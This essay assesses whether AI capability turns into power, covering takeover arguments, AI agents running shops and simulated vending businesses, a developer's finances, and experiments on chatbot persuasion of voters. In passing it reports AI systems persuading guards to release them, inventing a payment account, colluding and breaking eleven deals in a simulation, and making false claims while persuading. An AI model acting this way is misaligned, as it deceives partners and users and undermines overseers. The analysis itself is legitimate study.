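The steps don't always come in this order. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents in real businesses, put an agent called Luna in charge of a gift shop. Luna hired the staff before the shop opened, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). It hadn't earned any money yet, so its authority came from the owners of the business. A system that stole money or broke into other people's computers would also skip several steps.

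### Does capability bring power?

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) lists six kinds of task at which an AI system might outdo everyone else: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and economically productive work. Each skill could get the system something it lacks. Through productive work, it could earn money to spend on influence, services or hardware. Through social manipulation, it could recruit human supporters or persuade the people guarding it to let it out. A system good enough at improving itself could also acquire the other five skills.

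Carlsmith similarly links skill to power, but the systems he worries about must meet two further conditions. They make and carry out plans, and they base those plans on a fairly accurate representation of what they would gain from power over people. A model that only answers chemistry questions might be extremely capable without meeting either condition.

Patel doubts that the skills AI developers currently train for have much to do with power. He once defined intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains, and somebody asked him whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract concepts, the most powerful people clearly don't have the most of it. He thinks power comes from having the authority and trust to get many people to collaborate with you, and that a president, for example, is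 powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the government legitimate. He accepts that a digital mind could have a politician's skills and drives, but claims that getting better at tasks such as coding doesn't produce them.

These examples show that intelligence is not enough for power, but they don't show that it helps only a little. A trait can matter a great deal even if the people at the top don't have the most of it, because other traits matter too. People also differ from each other much less than a future AI system might differ from people, so comparing presidents with physicists is weak evidence about such a system.

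Patel does think intelligence matters for groups. He cites the economist Garett Jones, who argues that a person's IQ is only modestly correlated with their income, while a country's average IQ is strongly correlated with how well the country does. (Rich countries also have better schools and healthier children, so the correlation doesn't show whether IQ or wealth came first.) Patel concludes that automated firms will outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways", which he finds more likely than a single AI outthinking everybody.

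A reader who replied to Patel on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that a capable AI system could already be a group, because its owner can run as many copies as the available computing power allows. Thousands of copies, identical except for their tasks, might pursue shared goals in ways that people would find hard to prevent or even detect. Human groups need leaders to combine their members' different abilities, but one AI system might understand nature as well as a physicist and people as well as a politician.

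This is a good reply to the claim that power requires many collaborators, because the copies might work together without anyone having to win their trust. But it assumes the copies share goals, which depends on what people have told them to do. In the market Anthropic ran for its employees, agents haggled against each other because they represented different people. Each copy also needs computing power that somebody owns or rents, so the group needs resources to become large before it can use its size to get more.

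Patel's automated firm and the reader's thousands of copies could both describe a company in which AI does nearly all the work. The disagreement is about whether such a group would need anyone's consent. An ordinary firm needs customers, a bank and legal owners, and any of them can refuse to cooperate. Bostrom's system might get around them by deception or hacking.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its environment, which also depends on the access people give it. Capability could therefore keep rising without power rising too, and they want policy to focus on preventing increases in capability from becoming increases in power. Carlsmith, however, expects strong incentives to deploy capable agents. For example, a firm whose agents pay suppliers directly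 will work faster than one whose staff approve every invoice. A system good at hacking or persuasion might also gain access that nobody meant to give it. Narayanan and Kapoor think businesses have a reason to hold back, because giving an unreliable system too much freedom tends to cost them money. So far, experiments in which agents run small businesses mostly support this view.

### What AI agents earn when they run a business

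Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in early 2025. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, and dealt with customers through the office messaging service. People from Andon Labs restocked the shop and, without telling the model, also acted as its wholesaler.

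Claudius lost money. When one customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the soft drink Irn-Bru, which sells for $15 online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it paid for them, and for a while it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. It also offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were about 99% of its customers. When somebody pointed this out, Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

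Claudius did better in the second phase, according to Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025). It ran on newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5) with better tools for tracking customers, stock and costs, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. One of the most effective changes was to make Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them. The company also added an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, but it ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots, so it added labour without providing an independent check. Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. A third agent, which designed merchandise, did help the business, partly because it had a separate job.

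Anthropic still didn't let Claudius make payments without a human, and people still delivered the goods and stepped in when the agents got into trouble, sometimes over questions of authority. Claudius tried to hire a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, until someone told it that it wasn't allowed to hire anyone. Another time, a staff member convinced it that an employee called Mihir had been elected chief executive, and the project's overseers had to take back control. Outside Anthropic, Wall Street Journal reporters talked one of the vending agents into giving away its entire stock (Slashdot, *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store*, 2026).

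Models are hard to compare in a real office, where customers get bored or invent new tricks. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a simulation, created by Andon Labs, in which a model runs a vending machine business for a year and has to cope with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. The model's score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000, and Epoch AI notes that even the top models reach only a small fraction of that.

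In the summer of 2026, Andon Labs had three models run competing vending machines on the same simulated street. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. This is about 18% of the human estimate, but the comparison is loose because that estimate is for a version without these rivals. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) calls the $11,182 a profit, but a final balance also includes any money the model started with. Opus 5 broke eleven agreements along the way. A real business that did the same might soon run out of partners, so the simulation may overstate what this behaviour would earn.

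Luna's gift shop, Andon Market, is a harder test. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave the agent $100,000 and a payment card. The shop sells candles, snacks and books. After four months Luna had lost $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, citing a New York Times report. If the losses came out of the original $100,000, the rest would last about ten more weeks at the same rate.

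It is unclear how much of the loss was Luna's fault, because Andon Labs didn't run a second shop with a human manager for comparison. Four months' rent comes to $30,000, and a person who opened a boutique in the same place might also have lost money at first. Andon Labs' founders had never expected the business to be lucrative. But Luna clearly made some of the mistakes. It approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop with no staff and forced it to close.

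The company's café in Stockholm, which an agent called Mona manages, shows why early sales are a poor guide. In May 2026, PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) gave an upbeat account of the first two weeks. The Vietnamese site Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI* (2026) reports that the café had still not made a profit by November. After unsold pastries went to waste over the summer, Mona stopped ordering fresh food, which eliminated the waste but sent lunchtime customers elsewhere.

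Even if the business had made a profit, Luna would not have become rich, because Andon Labs owns it. Andon Labs also formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay. Luna does have some authority over them, in Weber's sense, since they work the shifts it assigns. In August it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, although *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that someone first had to remind it of the lateness policy it had written. Another employee told the Times that she has "to boss the boss". Luna's authority depends on Andon Labs, which could withdraw it at any time, and to some extent on the people it manages.

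These experiments are small, were designed to find failures, and measure only what agents earn when left largely to themselves. Customers paid Anthropic nearly $17 billion between July and September 2026, mostly for work done by models from the same family as Claudius and Luna. In that work, the customer usually chooses the task, checks the result and bears the loss if it is wrong. AI capability can therefore produce a great deal of wealth for developers and their customers long before an agent can run a gift shop on its own.

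### Counting a developer's wealth

Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, shortly before its initial public offering. OpenAI has postponed its own listing until next year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), so it has no comparable prospectus, and anyone assessing it has to rely more on company announcements and press reports. An assessor should mark any figure that comes from unnamed people and keep it separate from figures in a filing, because a company can face legal penalties for misleading investors in a filing.

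The figures below come mainly from The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), which summarises the amended filing of 2 November. The third-quarter results were still unaudited (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*, 2026).

| Measure | Anthropic's figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
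| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | All costs |
| Run-rate revenue | $67.8 billion (the same quarter times four) | Whether sales will hold up for a year |
| Operating result, same quarter | Loss of $567 million | Changes in the value of its financing |
| Net result, same quarter | Loss of $23.29 billion | How little of the loss was cash |
| Cash and short-term investments, 30 September | $131.8 billion | Money already promised to others |
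| Commitments to buy and lease | $895.4 billion | Another $150–175 billion in estimated payments for computing power |
| Spending on computing power, same quarter | About $10 billion | How much capacity the money bought |
| Valuation at the offer price of $83 | $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion including employees' options and restricted shares | Whether anyone could sell at that price |

Run-rate revenue is revenue from a recent period scaled up to a year. It is useful for a company that is growing quickly, but it is easy to mistake for money the company has received. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) gives revenue of more than $6.6 million per employee over the previous twelve months and about 5,300 employees, which implies a total of about $35 billion. Anthropic's run rate is nearly twice that. Some companies base their run rate on a single month, which makes it more sensitive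 to one good month.

Profit can be measured in several ways. For the first half of 2026, Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion, an operating loss of $693 million and an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion. Most of the net loss, $72.4 billion, came from convertible notes, which are loans that investors can swap for shares, and similar instruments. When investors value Anthropic more highly, the notes become worth more, and the company must record the increase as a loss. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports the adjusted figure, which also leaves out the cost of paying employees in shares. The net loss is the least informative of the three for an assessor who wants to know what the company can spend.

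A company's valuation is its share price multiplied by its number of shares. On 19 November, Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, a third above the offer price. The increase added roughly $500 billion to the larger of the two valuations without giving Anthropic any more cash. A high valuation does let a company raise money by issuing new shares, and Anthropic received about $79.4 billion this way, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Most of the remaining value belongs to shareholders. Amazon and Google each hold stakes worth more than $100 billion.

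Shareholders also don't necessarily decide what a company does. Anthropic's seven co-founders control 50.1% of the vote through a single special share, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. Someone who buys Anthropic shares on the stock market gets a claim on its future profits but can't outvote the co-founders or the trust.

### What a developer can spend freely

A company can have high revenue and still have little money to use as it likes. In 2025, Anthropic had revenue of $4.59 billion and an operating loss of $8.06 billion, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). That is about $2.76 in operating costs for every dollar of revenue. A company in that position depends on money from investors, who usually provide it for a purpose, such as building the next model. If the company spends some of it on something else, it has to raise more money sooner.

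Anthropic's future payments now constrain it more than cash burn does. In the first half of 2026, its operations brought in $3.93 billion in cash and it spent $482 million on equipment and other long-term assets, leaving about $3.45 billion. But Tully counts $630 billion in contracts for computing power in the original filing, and 70% of that amount is non-cancellable, so Anthropic has to pay about $441 billion whether or not it uses the capacity.

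Other counts of these commitments range from more than $500 billion to $895.4 billion, because they cover different contracts and dates. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) cites a New York Times tally of up to $807 billion, which includes deals that depend on how much capacity the suppliers deliver.

By a rough estimate, Anthropic has $167 billion in discretionary resources, if future revenue covers all its other running costs. This is its $131.8 billion in cash, minus the $69.8 billion in commitments due within twelve months, plus $79.4 billion from the share offering and $26 billion from shares sold privately to six technology companies, among them Nvidia and Microsoft. But more than $825 billion in commitments falls due later. Most of the $167 billion is free if sales keep growing fast, because revenue can then pay for those commitments,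 but Anthropic would need nearly all of it for them if sales stall.

Even in the pessimistic case, the company would have substantial money to spend on influencing any single decision. A billion dollars is about 0.6% of $167 billion, but it is a large sum in a lawsuit, an acquisition or a political campaign. The assessor should compare what an actor has available with the cost of influencing a particular decision.

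### From revenue to computing power and back

Developers commit large sums to computing power because they need it both to train new models and to run existing ones for customers. They spend the revenue from those customers on more computing power, which they use to train better models and serve more people. This brings in more revenue, so each round of investment can be larger than the last.

Anthropic's accounts fit this description fairly well. Its revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025. For most of this time, revenue did not cover the cost of the loop. Computing and infrastructure cost 201% of revenue in the first half of 2025, and investors had to make up the difference. That share fell to 55% in the first half of 2026. Existing customers also spent about nine times as much as a year earlier. Better models probably explain part of that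 increase, but a company that moves from a small trial to using the same model everywhere will also spend more, and the filing doesn't show how much each contributed.

There may also be a shorter loop, in which a capable model helps build its successor. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September. This self-reported figure doesn't measure Claude's share of research progress, since somebody still has to decide what to try. Anthropic's workforce also grew by about 170% in a year, so the company was probably not replacing its researchers.

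Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 showed how the loop can slow down. Revenue rose 47%, after more than doubling in the second quarter, but the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss. It blamed the loss mainly on $5 billion of computing capacity that it had secured at short notice, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026). Short-term capacity cost much more than multiyear contracts would have. Spending on computing power rose from about 48% of revenue in the second quarter to 59% in the third. Each dollar of revenue bought less capacity, which is also why spending is an imperfect measure of computing power.

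Developers can avoid the high prices by ordering years ahead, but they must then guess future demand. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) calculates that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its commitments. If demand for its coding tools is close to saturation, the loop could reverse, with fixed payments using up money that would otherwise have paid for training the next model.

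Rivals can also weaken the link between capability and income through *distillation*, which means training their own systems on a model's outputs. They pay the model's developer for those outputs, which adds to its revenue at first but helps create a competitor. Developers can deliberately slow the loop between capability and income themselves. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns.

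Some of the money invested in Anthropic returns to its investors as payment for cloud services. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services. Google is also a large shareholder and supplier. When Anthropic's sales grow, both companies receive part of the gain, as suppliers and as shareholders. An assessor who counts all of Anthropic's revenue toward Anthropic's power will overlook their share, and adding up the wealth of all three companies may count the same dollars twice.

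### How quickly a small share could grow

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an AI-enabled actor produces 0.05% of the world's output. Its output triples every year, while everyone else's grows by 3%. After t years its share is

share = 0.05 × 3ᵗ / (0.05 × 3ᵗ + 99.95 × 1.03ᵗ)

| Year | Actor's output | Everyone else's output | Actor's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 99.95 | 0.05% |
| 1 | 0.15 | 102.95 | 0.15% |
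| 2 | 0.45 | 106.04 | 0.4% |
| 3 | 1.35 | 109.22 | 1.2% |
| 4 | 4.05 | 112.49 | 3.5% |
| 5 | 12.15 | 115.87 | 9.5% |

For three years the actor would hardly show up in economic statistics, but in the fifth year it would account for about 70% of world economic growth. The calculation is useful mainly because it shows that anyone who waits until the actor's share of the world economy looks important will have very little time left to respond. By the seventh year that share would be 47%, which suggests that at least one of the assumptions must fail before then.

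The assumption of steady tripling will probably fail first. It requires growth of about 32% every quarter. Anthropic's revenue is still growing faster than that, but its growth rate fell sharply between the second and third quarters of 2026. If the actor tripled its output for two years and then grew by 50% a year, its share after five years would be 1.3% instead of 9.5%. With steady tripling, output in the fifth year would be 243 times what it was at the start. Unless the actor became much more efficient, it would need about 243 times as much computing power, and the electricity and buildings to support it.

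The assumption that everyone else grows at 3% is also questionable. An actor that produces 0.05% of output can grow without affecting the others much, but one that produces 10% changes their growth. If it takes business from them, they grow by less than 3% and its share rises faster than in the table. If it makes them more productive, its share rises more slowly.

Revenue is also a poor measure of output here. Economists count only the value a company adds to what it buys, and Anthropic spends more than half of its revenue on computing power. If a developer's sales equal 1% of the world's output, its own contribution may be less than half of that, and much of the rest comes from cloud companies and chipmakers.

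The table also treats the actor as one owner with one plan. If the 9.5% instead belonged to 200 competing firms using similar AI systems, each would have about 0.05%, the share the single actor started with.

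## Measuring influence through conversation

Having an AI system talk to people is one direct way to turn money and computing power into influence. This influence is also relatively easy to measure, because researchers can randomly choose who gets the persuasive conversation. The main experiments had well over 100,000 participants in total, although some people may have taken part in more than one.

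### How a persuasion experiment works

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot can persuade people that Britain should build more nuclear power stations. Participants first rate their agreement with that statement from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns each participant to a conversation in which the chatbot argues for nuclear power or a control conversation about something unrelated, such as recycling. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again. If both groups start at an average of 45, and the first rises to 59 and the control group to 46, the chatbot's effect is 13 points. This is the first group's 14-point rise minus the control group's 1-point rise, which happened without any attempt at persuasion.

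This is the same comparison as in Dahl's M, with average ratings in place of probabilities. The first rating is optional, but it makes the estimate more precise, because most of the differences between people's final ratings existed before they talked to the chatbot.

The 13 points are an average, so every participant might have moved by 13 points, or a quarter of them by 52 while the rest did not move. Participants rate the policy and not the chatbot, which matters because how persuasive a message seems to people is rarely correlated with how much it persuades them, as Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They criticise OpenAI for relying mainly on such impressions when it assessed its o1 model.

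People who drop out can bias the comparison. If those who hate being argued with leave before the second rating, the chatbot will look more persuasive than it was. Researchers therefore report how many people left each group, and they can recalculate the effect under pessimistic assumptions about those who left.

### AI against laypeople, debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with people who were good at persuasion and had strong reasons to try. The researchers, several of them from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. They registered their plans for all four before collecting data. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten British policy proposals in writing, for a median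 of 14 minutes. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or to a model from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or xAI.

| Human persuaders | Pay and preparation | Effect compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top 10% | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 selected laypeople, the best of 1,154 in a four-round tournament | £24 an hour, about £8 more per conversation, prizes of up to £1,000 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
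| 19 professional canvassers, with a median of about 10,000 career conversations | £140 an hour, issues a week ahead, the same prizes | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | £30 an hour, about 8 hours of paid research, about £8.50 more per conversation, the same prizes | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | As before, with 8 hours of coaching and about £10 more per conversation | 9.7 | 4.1 (second study only) |

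The debaters chose the ten issues by vote, and the other groups had to argue the same ones. Debaters were paid in proportion to their effect, earning £15 per conversation if they matched the AI. Their effect was still 4.6 points smaller than the AI's (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1). Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

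An average could hide a few brilliant individuals, so the researchers estimated a separate effect for each of the 275 laypeople and debaters. The best of them, a coached debater, scored 9.9 points, four below the AI's average of 13.9 in the same two studies. The method pulls extreme scores toward the group average, but an analysis without that adjustment also found no convincing exception to the AI's lead. In two of the studies, people left the human conversations more often than the AI ones, but the AI stayed ahead even under unfavourable assumptions about who had left.

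The coaching lasted two four-hour sessions. Debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their past conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message, but their persuasiveness rose by only about one point, which could easily be chance. Measured within each study, the AI's lead shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1. This 1.9-point drop is larger than the debaters' gain, so the AI probably also did slightly worse the second time.

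Limiting the AI's speed and reply length made much more difference than coaching its opponents. Debaters in the first study took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. In the second study, the researchers made some of the AI persuaders wait about 92 seconds and keep to about 55 words. The lead these persuaders had over the coached debaters disappeared, with a difference of 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

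This constraint changed speed and length together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. The chat software also slowed the human persuaders, because nobody could paste text and human persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. The researchers needed these rules to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, but a campaign worker with a file of prepared answers would be faster than these debaters.

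The fourth experiment measured donations. Eighteen canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, competed with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. After the conversation, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, a lead of 14.7 percentage points as a share of the bonus. The share of people who gave anything was only 6 points higher with the AI, and much of the difference came from donors giving more.

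AI did better than professional fundraisers, at least in writing and with £1 at stake. AppcoUK's own figures for Save the Children show £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36 each. Nobody has shown that AI would have the same lead with gifts of that size.

### Why more claims persuade more people

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI was more persuasive because it fitted more information into each conversation. They counted fact-checkable claims, such as statements about the cost of a policy or the result of a trial. Unconstrained AI made about 37 per conversation and constrained AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, they could no longer detect a difference in persuasiveness between AI and people.

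Participants' ratings fit this explanation. When the AI had to be slow and brief, people rated its arguments weaker and said they had learned less, by about 12 points on each scale. They also felt less understood, by about 7 points, and found the AI more human.

The number of claims probably doesn't fully explain persuasiveness. After coaching, the debaters made 54% more claims, or about 1.6 more per conversation, which implies a total of between four and five. Constrained AI made more than twice that many and was no more persuasive. The researchers randomly varied speed and length, which changed the number of claims, so a long message might persuade for other reasons, such as looking thorough. They say they can't tell whether each claim adds a little, whether more claims make it likelier that one of them suits the listener, or whether people just take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

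An earlier and larger study found the same pattern among AI systems. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. They tried eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, producing an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible.

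The accuracy of a chatbot's claims seems to matter surprisingly little to how persuasive it is. In the 2025 study, a version of GPT-4o with the facts-and-evidence instruction made more than 25 claims per conversation, but only 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims didn't seem to be what persuaded people, because telling one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on the study, told Science News that lies aren't more compelling than the truth (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). A likelier explanation for the lower accuracy is that a model told to produce many facts runs out of accurate ones.

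Listeners in the 2026 experiments didn't catch persuaders' errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied. Measuring only persuasive effect would therefore miss how a system persuades people, so assessors should also fact-check a sample of the conversations.

The claims explanation also helps explain two results that seem to contradict these findings. Chen and colleagues found no detectable difference between a chatbot arguing for an immigration policy and a three-minute video of a teacher doing the same. In a second experiment, 30–60 second campaign advertisements did as well as a chatbot or slightly better. But the researchers had based their prompts on the training of human canvassers, who listen and build rapport. In the first experiment, the chatbot wrote a median of 258 words in a whole conversation,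 fewer than the AI in the 2026 study averaged in a single reply.

### Who can get a persuasive model

The 2025 study suggests that a model's size increases its persuasiveness less than one might expect, so this kind of influence may not be limited to those who can afford the largest models. Across all models, ten times as much computing power for training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage.

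The researchers also trained a second model on 56,283 past conversations to predict how much a given reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies, and the second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with one version of GPT-4o. A small organisation could afford to do the same, and the safeguards that large developers put on their own models would not affect it.

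Giving the model a participant's opinions or demographic details added less than half a point on average. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly better than a generic one, and it found no clear advantage for interactive messages. In the 2025 study of nearly 77,000 participants, however, conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. The size of that sample makes the estimate hard to dismiss, but the two studies used different formats in different countries.

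### Voters and candidates

People may hold firmer views about a presidential candidate than about the details of a policy. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested whether chatbots could change voters' views of candidates before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates. According to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points toward Trump. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

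The researchers also asked how people would vote if the election were held that day. In Canada, participants who talked to the pro-Carney chatbot were 8.4 percentage points more likely to choose Carney than those who talked to the chatbot for his rival, Pierre Poilievre. This difference combines the effects of two chatbots that pushed in opposite directions. Support for Carney in the first group rose by 5.0 points from before the conversation to after it. The second figure is a better measure of what one campaign's chatbot achieves, and a comparison with a neutral conversation would be better still.

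The pro-Poilievre chatbot was also less persuasive when the researchers told it to avoid facts and evidence, with the gain in his support falling from 7.2 points to 2.5. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that the chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

### When attitudes and actions come apart

Most of these experiments measure what people say they think. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 British adults, that tested whether people also act. A chatbot tried to get them to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament, child poverty or the treatment of pigs. To count as having signed, they had to open a separate page, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates and press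 the button.

The chatbots raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Unlike the attitude scores, these figures are shares of people, so in the second experiment about one person in five signed who otherwise would not have. But the versions that changed attitudes most did not get the most signatures. In the second experiment, giving facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for signatures, raising the signing rate by 16.2 points. A chatbot that could mix all the strategies raised it by 23.7. The correlation between a version's effect on attitudes and its effect on signing was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second.

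These correlations come from very few data points. By a rough calculation, the 95% interval for the second runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so a strong relationship could still exist. The better evidence is that attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern in the American election, where chatbots changed the preferences of voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate and made that candidate's supporters slightly more likely to say they would vote.

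A campaign may therefore gain more by getting sympathetic people to act than by arguing with opponents, and a survey of attitudes could miss this influence entirely. The donation experiment, where AI beat the canvassers at getting people to give, is consistent with this. The AI was instructed to explain what a donation achieves, a strategy the researchers took from the petition experiments because it had moved people to act.

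### How long the effect lasts

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants in their contest between AI and human experts. In the attitude studies, 2,782 people responded, five to ten months after their conversation (median ten). AI had moved these people's attitudes by 12.9 points immediately after the conversation, and 1.9 points remained in September (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

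The earlier follow-ups came much sooner.

| Study | Time since the conversation | Share of AI's effect that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), policy issues | One month | 36–42% |
| Lin and colleagues, candidates | More than a month | About a third |
| Chen and colleagues, immigration | Five weeks | 57% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), policy issues | Median of ten months | 14% |

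These figures come from different topics and models, so they don't form a single curve, but they suggest that much of the effect fades within weeks. The timing of a conversation therefore matters a lot. If a chatbot reaches voters in the final week of a campaign, its effect has to last only a few days.

The donation effect didn't last either. About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice, and could no longer detect an effect from the AI or the canvassers. The AI's estimated lead was 1.4 points, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0, so a small advantage may have survived. The charity still keeps the original donations, though. If an actor needs only one action, such as a signature or a payment, it doesn't matter much whether the effect lasts.

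The researchers did not preregister this follow-up, and only some of the participants returned for it. Return rates were similar for the AI and human conversations, and the AI's lead remained after correcting for participants who did not return. Nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations sustain or strengthen the effect. This gap is important because many people talk to the same chatbot every day.

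### From the laboratory to a population

These experiments show what happens to people who have the conversation. To estimate the effect on a population, an assessor also needs to know how many people will have one:

mean shift = share of people who finish a conversation × effect on those who do

Suppose a campaign contacts a million people and 5% of them finish a conversation like those in the 2026 attitude studies. If those 50,000 people move by 12.9 points on average and the other 950,000 don't move, the mean shift across everyone contacted is 0.05 × 12.9, or about 0.65 points. After ten months, it is 0.05 × 1.9, or about 0.1 points, with a range of 0.02 to 0.17 based on the follow-up's confidence interval.

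The calculation assumes that people who finish the conversation respond like paid volunteers in a study, and that the change in their views fades at the same rate. It assumes that those who ignore the chatbot are unaffected, although an unwanted message might irritate them, or a friend who talked to it might pass on its arguments. It also counts one conversation per person and leaves out any reply from the other side. The result is a shift on an attitude scale, and turning it into votes would require knowing how many people were close enough to the middle to switch.

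The 5% may be the weakest number. Chen and colleagues advertised a political chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered $1 to anyone who talked to it. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 (0.9%) had a conversation in which they wrote at least two statements.

| Share who finish a conversation | Mean shift at once | After ten months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9%, as with the paid advertisement | 0.1 points | 0.02 points |
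| 5% | 0.65 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 6.5 | 0.95 |

At the advertisement's rate, the campaign would have to reach about 5.7 million people to get its 50,000 conversations. The last row is hypothetical, and is closer to what could happen if someone added a persuasive instruction to a chatbot that half the population already used.

### How far the laboratory results carry over

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to take part, usually for money, and many were very attentive. Chen and colleagues asked twelve specialists what share of a video's effect in a survey experiment would remain if the video ran as an advertisement people couldn't skip. The median answer was 14%, and answers ranged from 1% to 60%. If chatbots' effects shrank by the same proportion, the 0.65 points above would become 0.09. Their effects may shrink less, since someone who chooses to have a conversation is at least reading it.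 But transcripts showed that people who came through the advertisements engaged less than paid survey participants.

Paid participants might also just say what they think the researchers want to hear. The follow-up counts against this, since people would have little reason to keep pleasing a researcher ten months later. AI's lead over human persuaders was also statistically significant in 45 of the 49 subgroups examined in the 2026 study, so it doesn't depend on one unusual kind of volunteer. These results don't show how people who would never sign up for a survey would respond.

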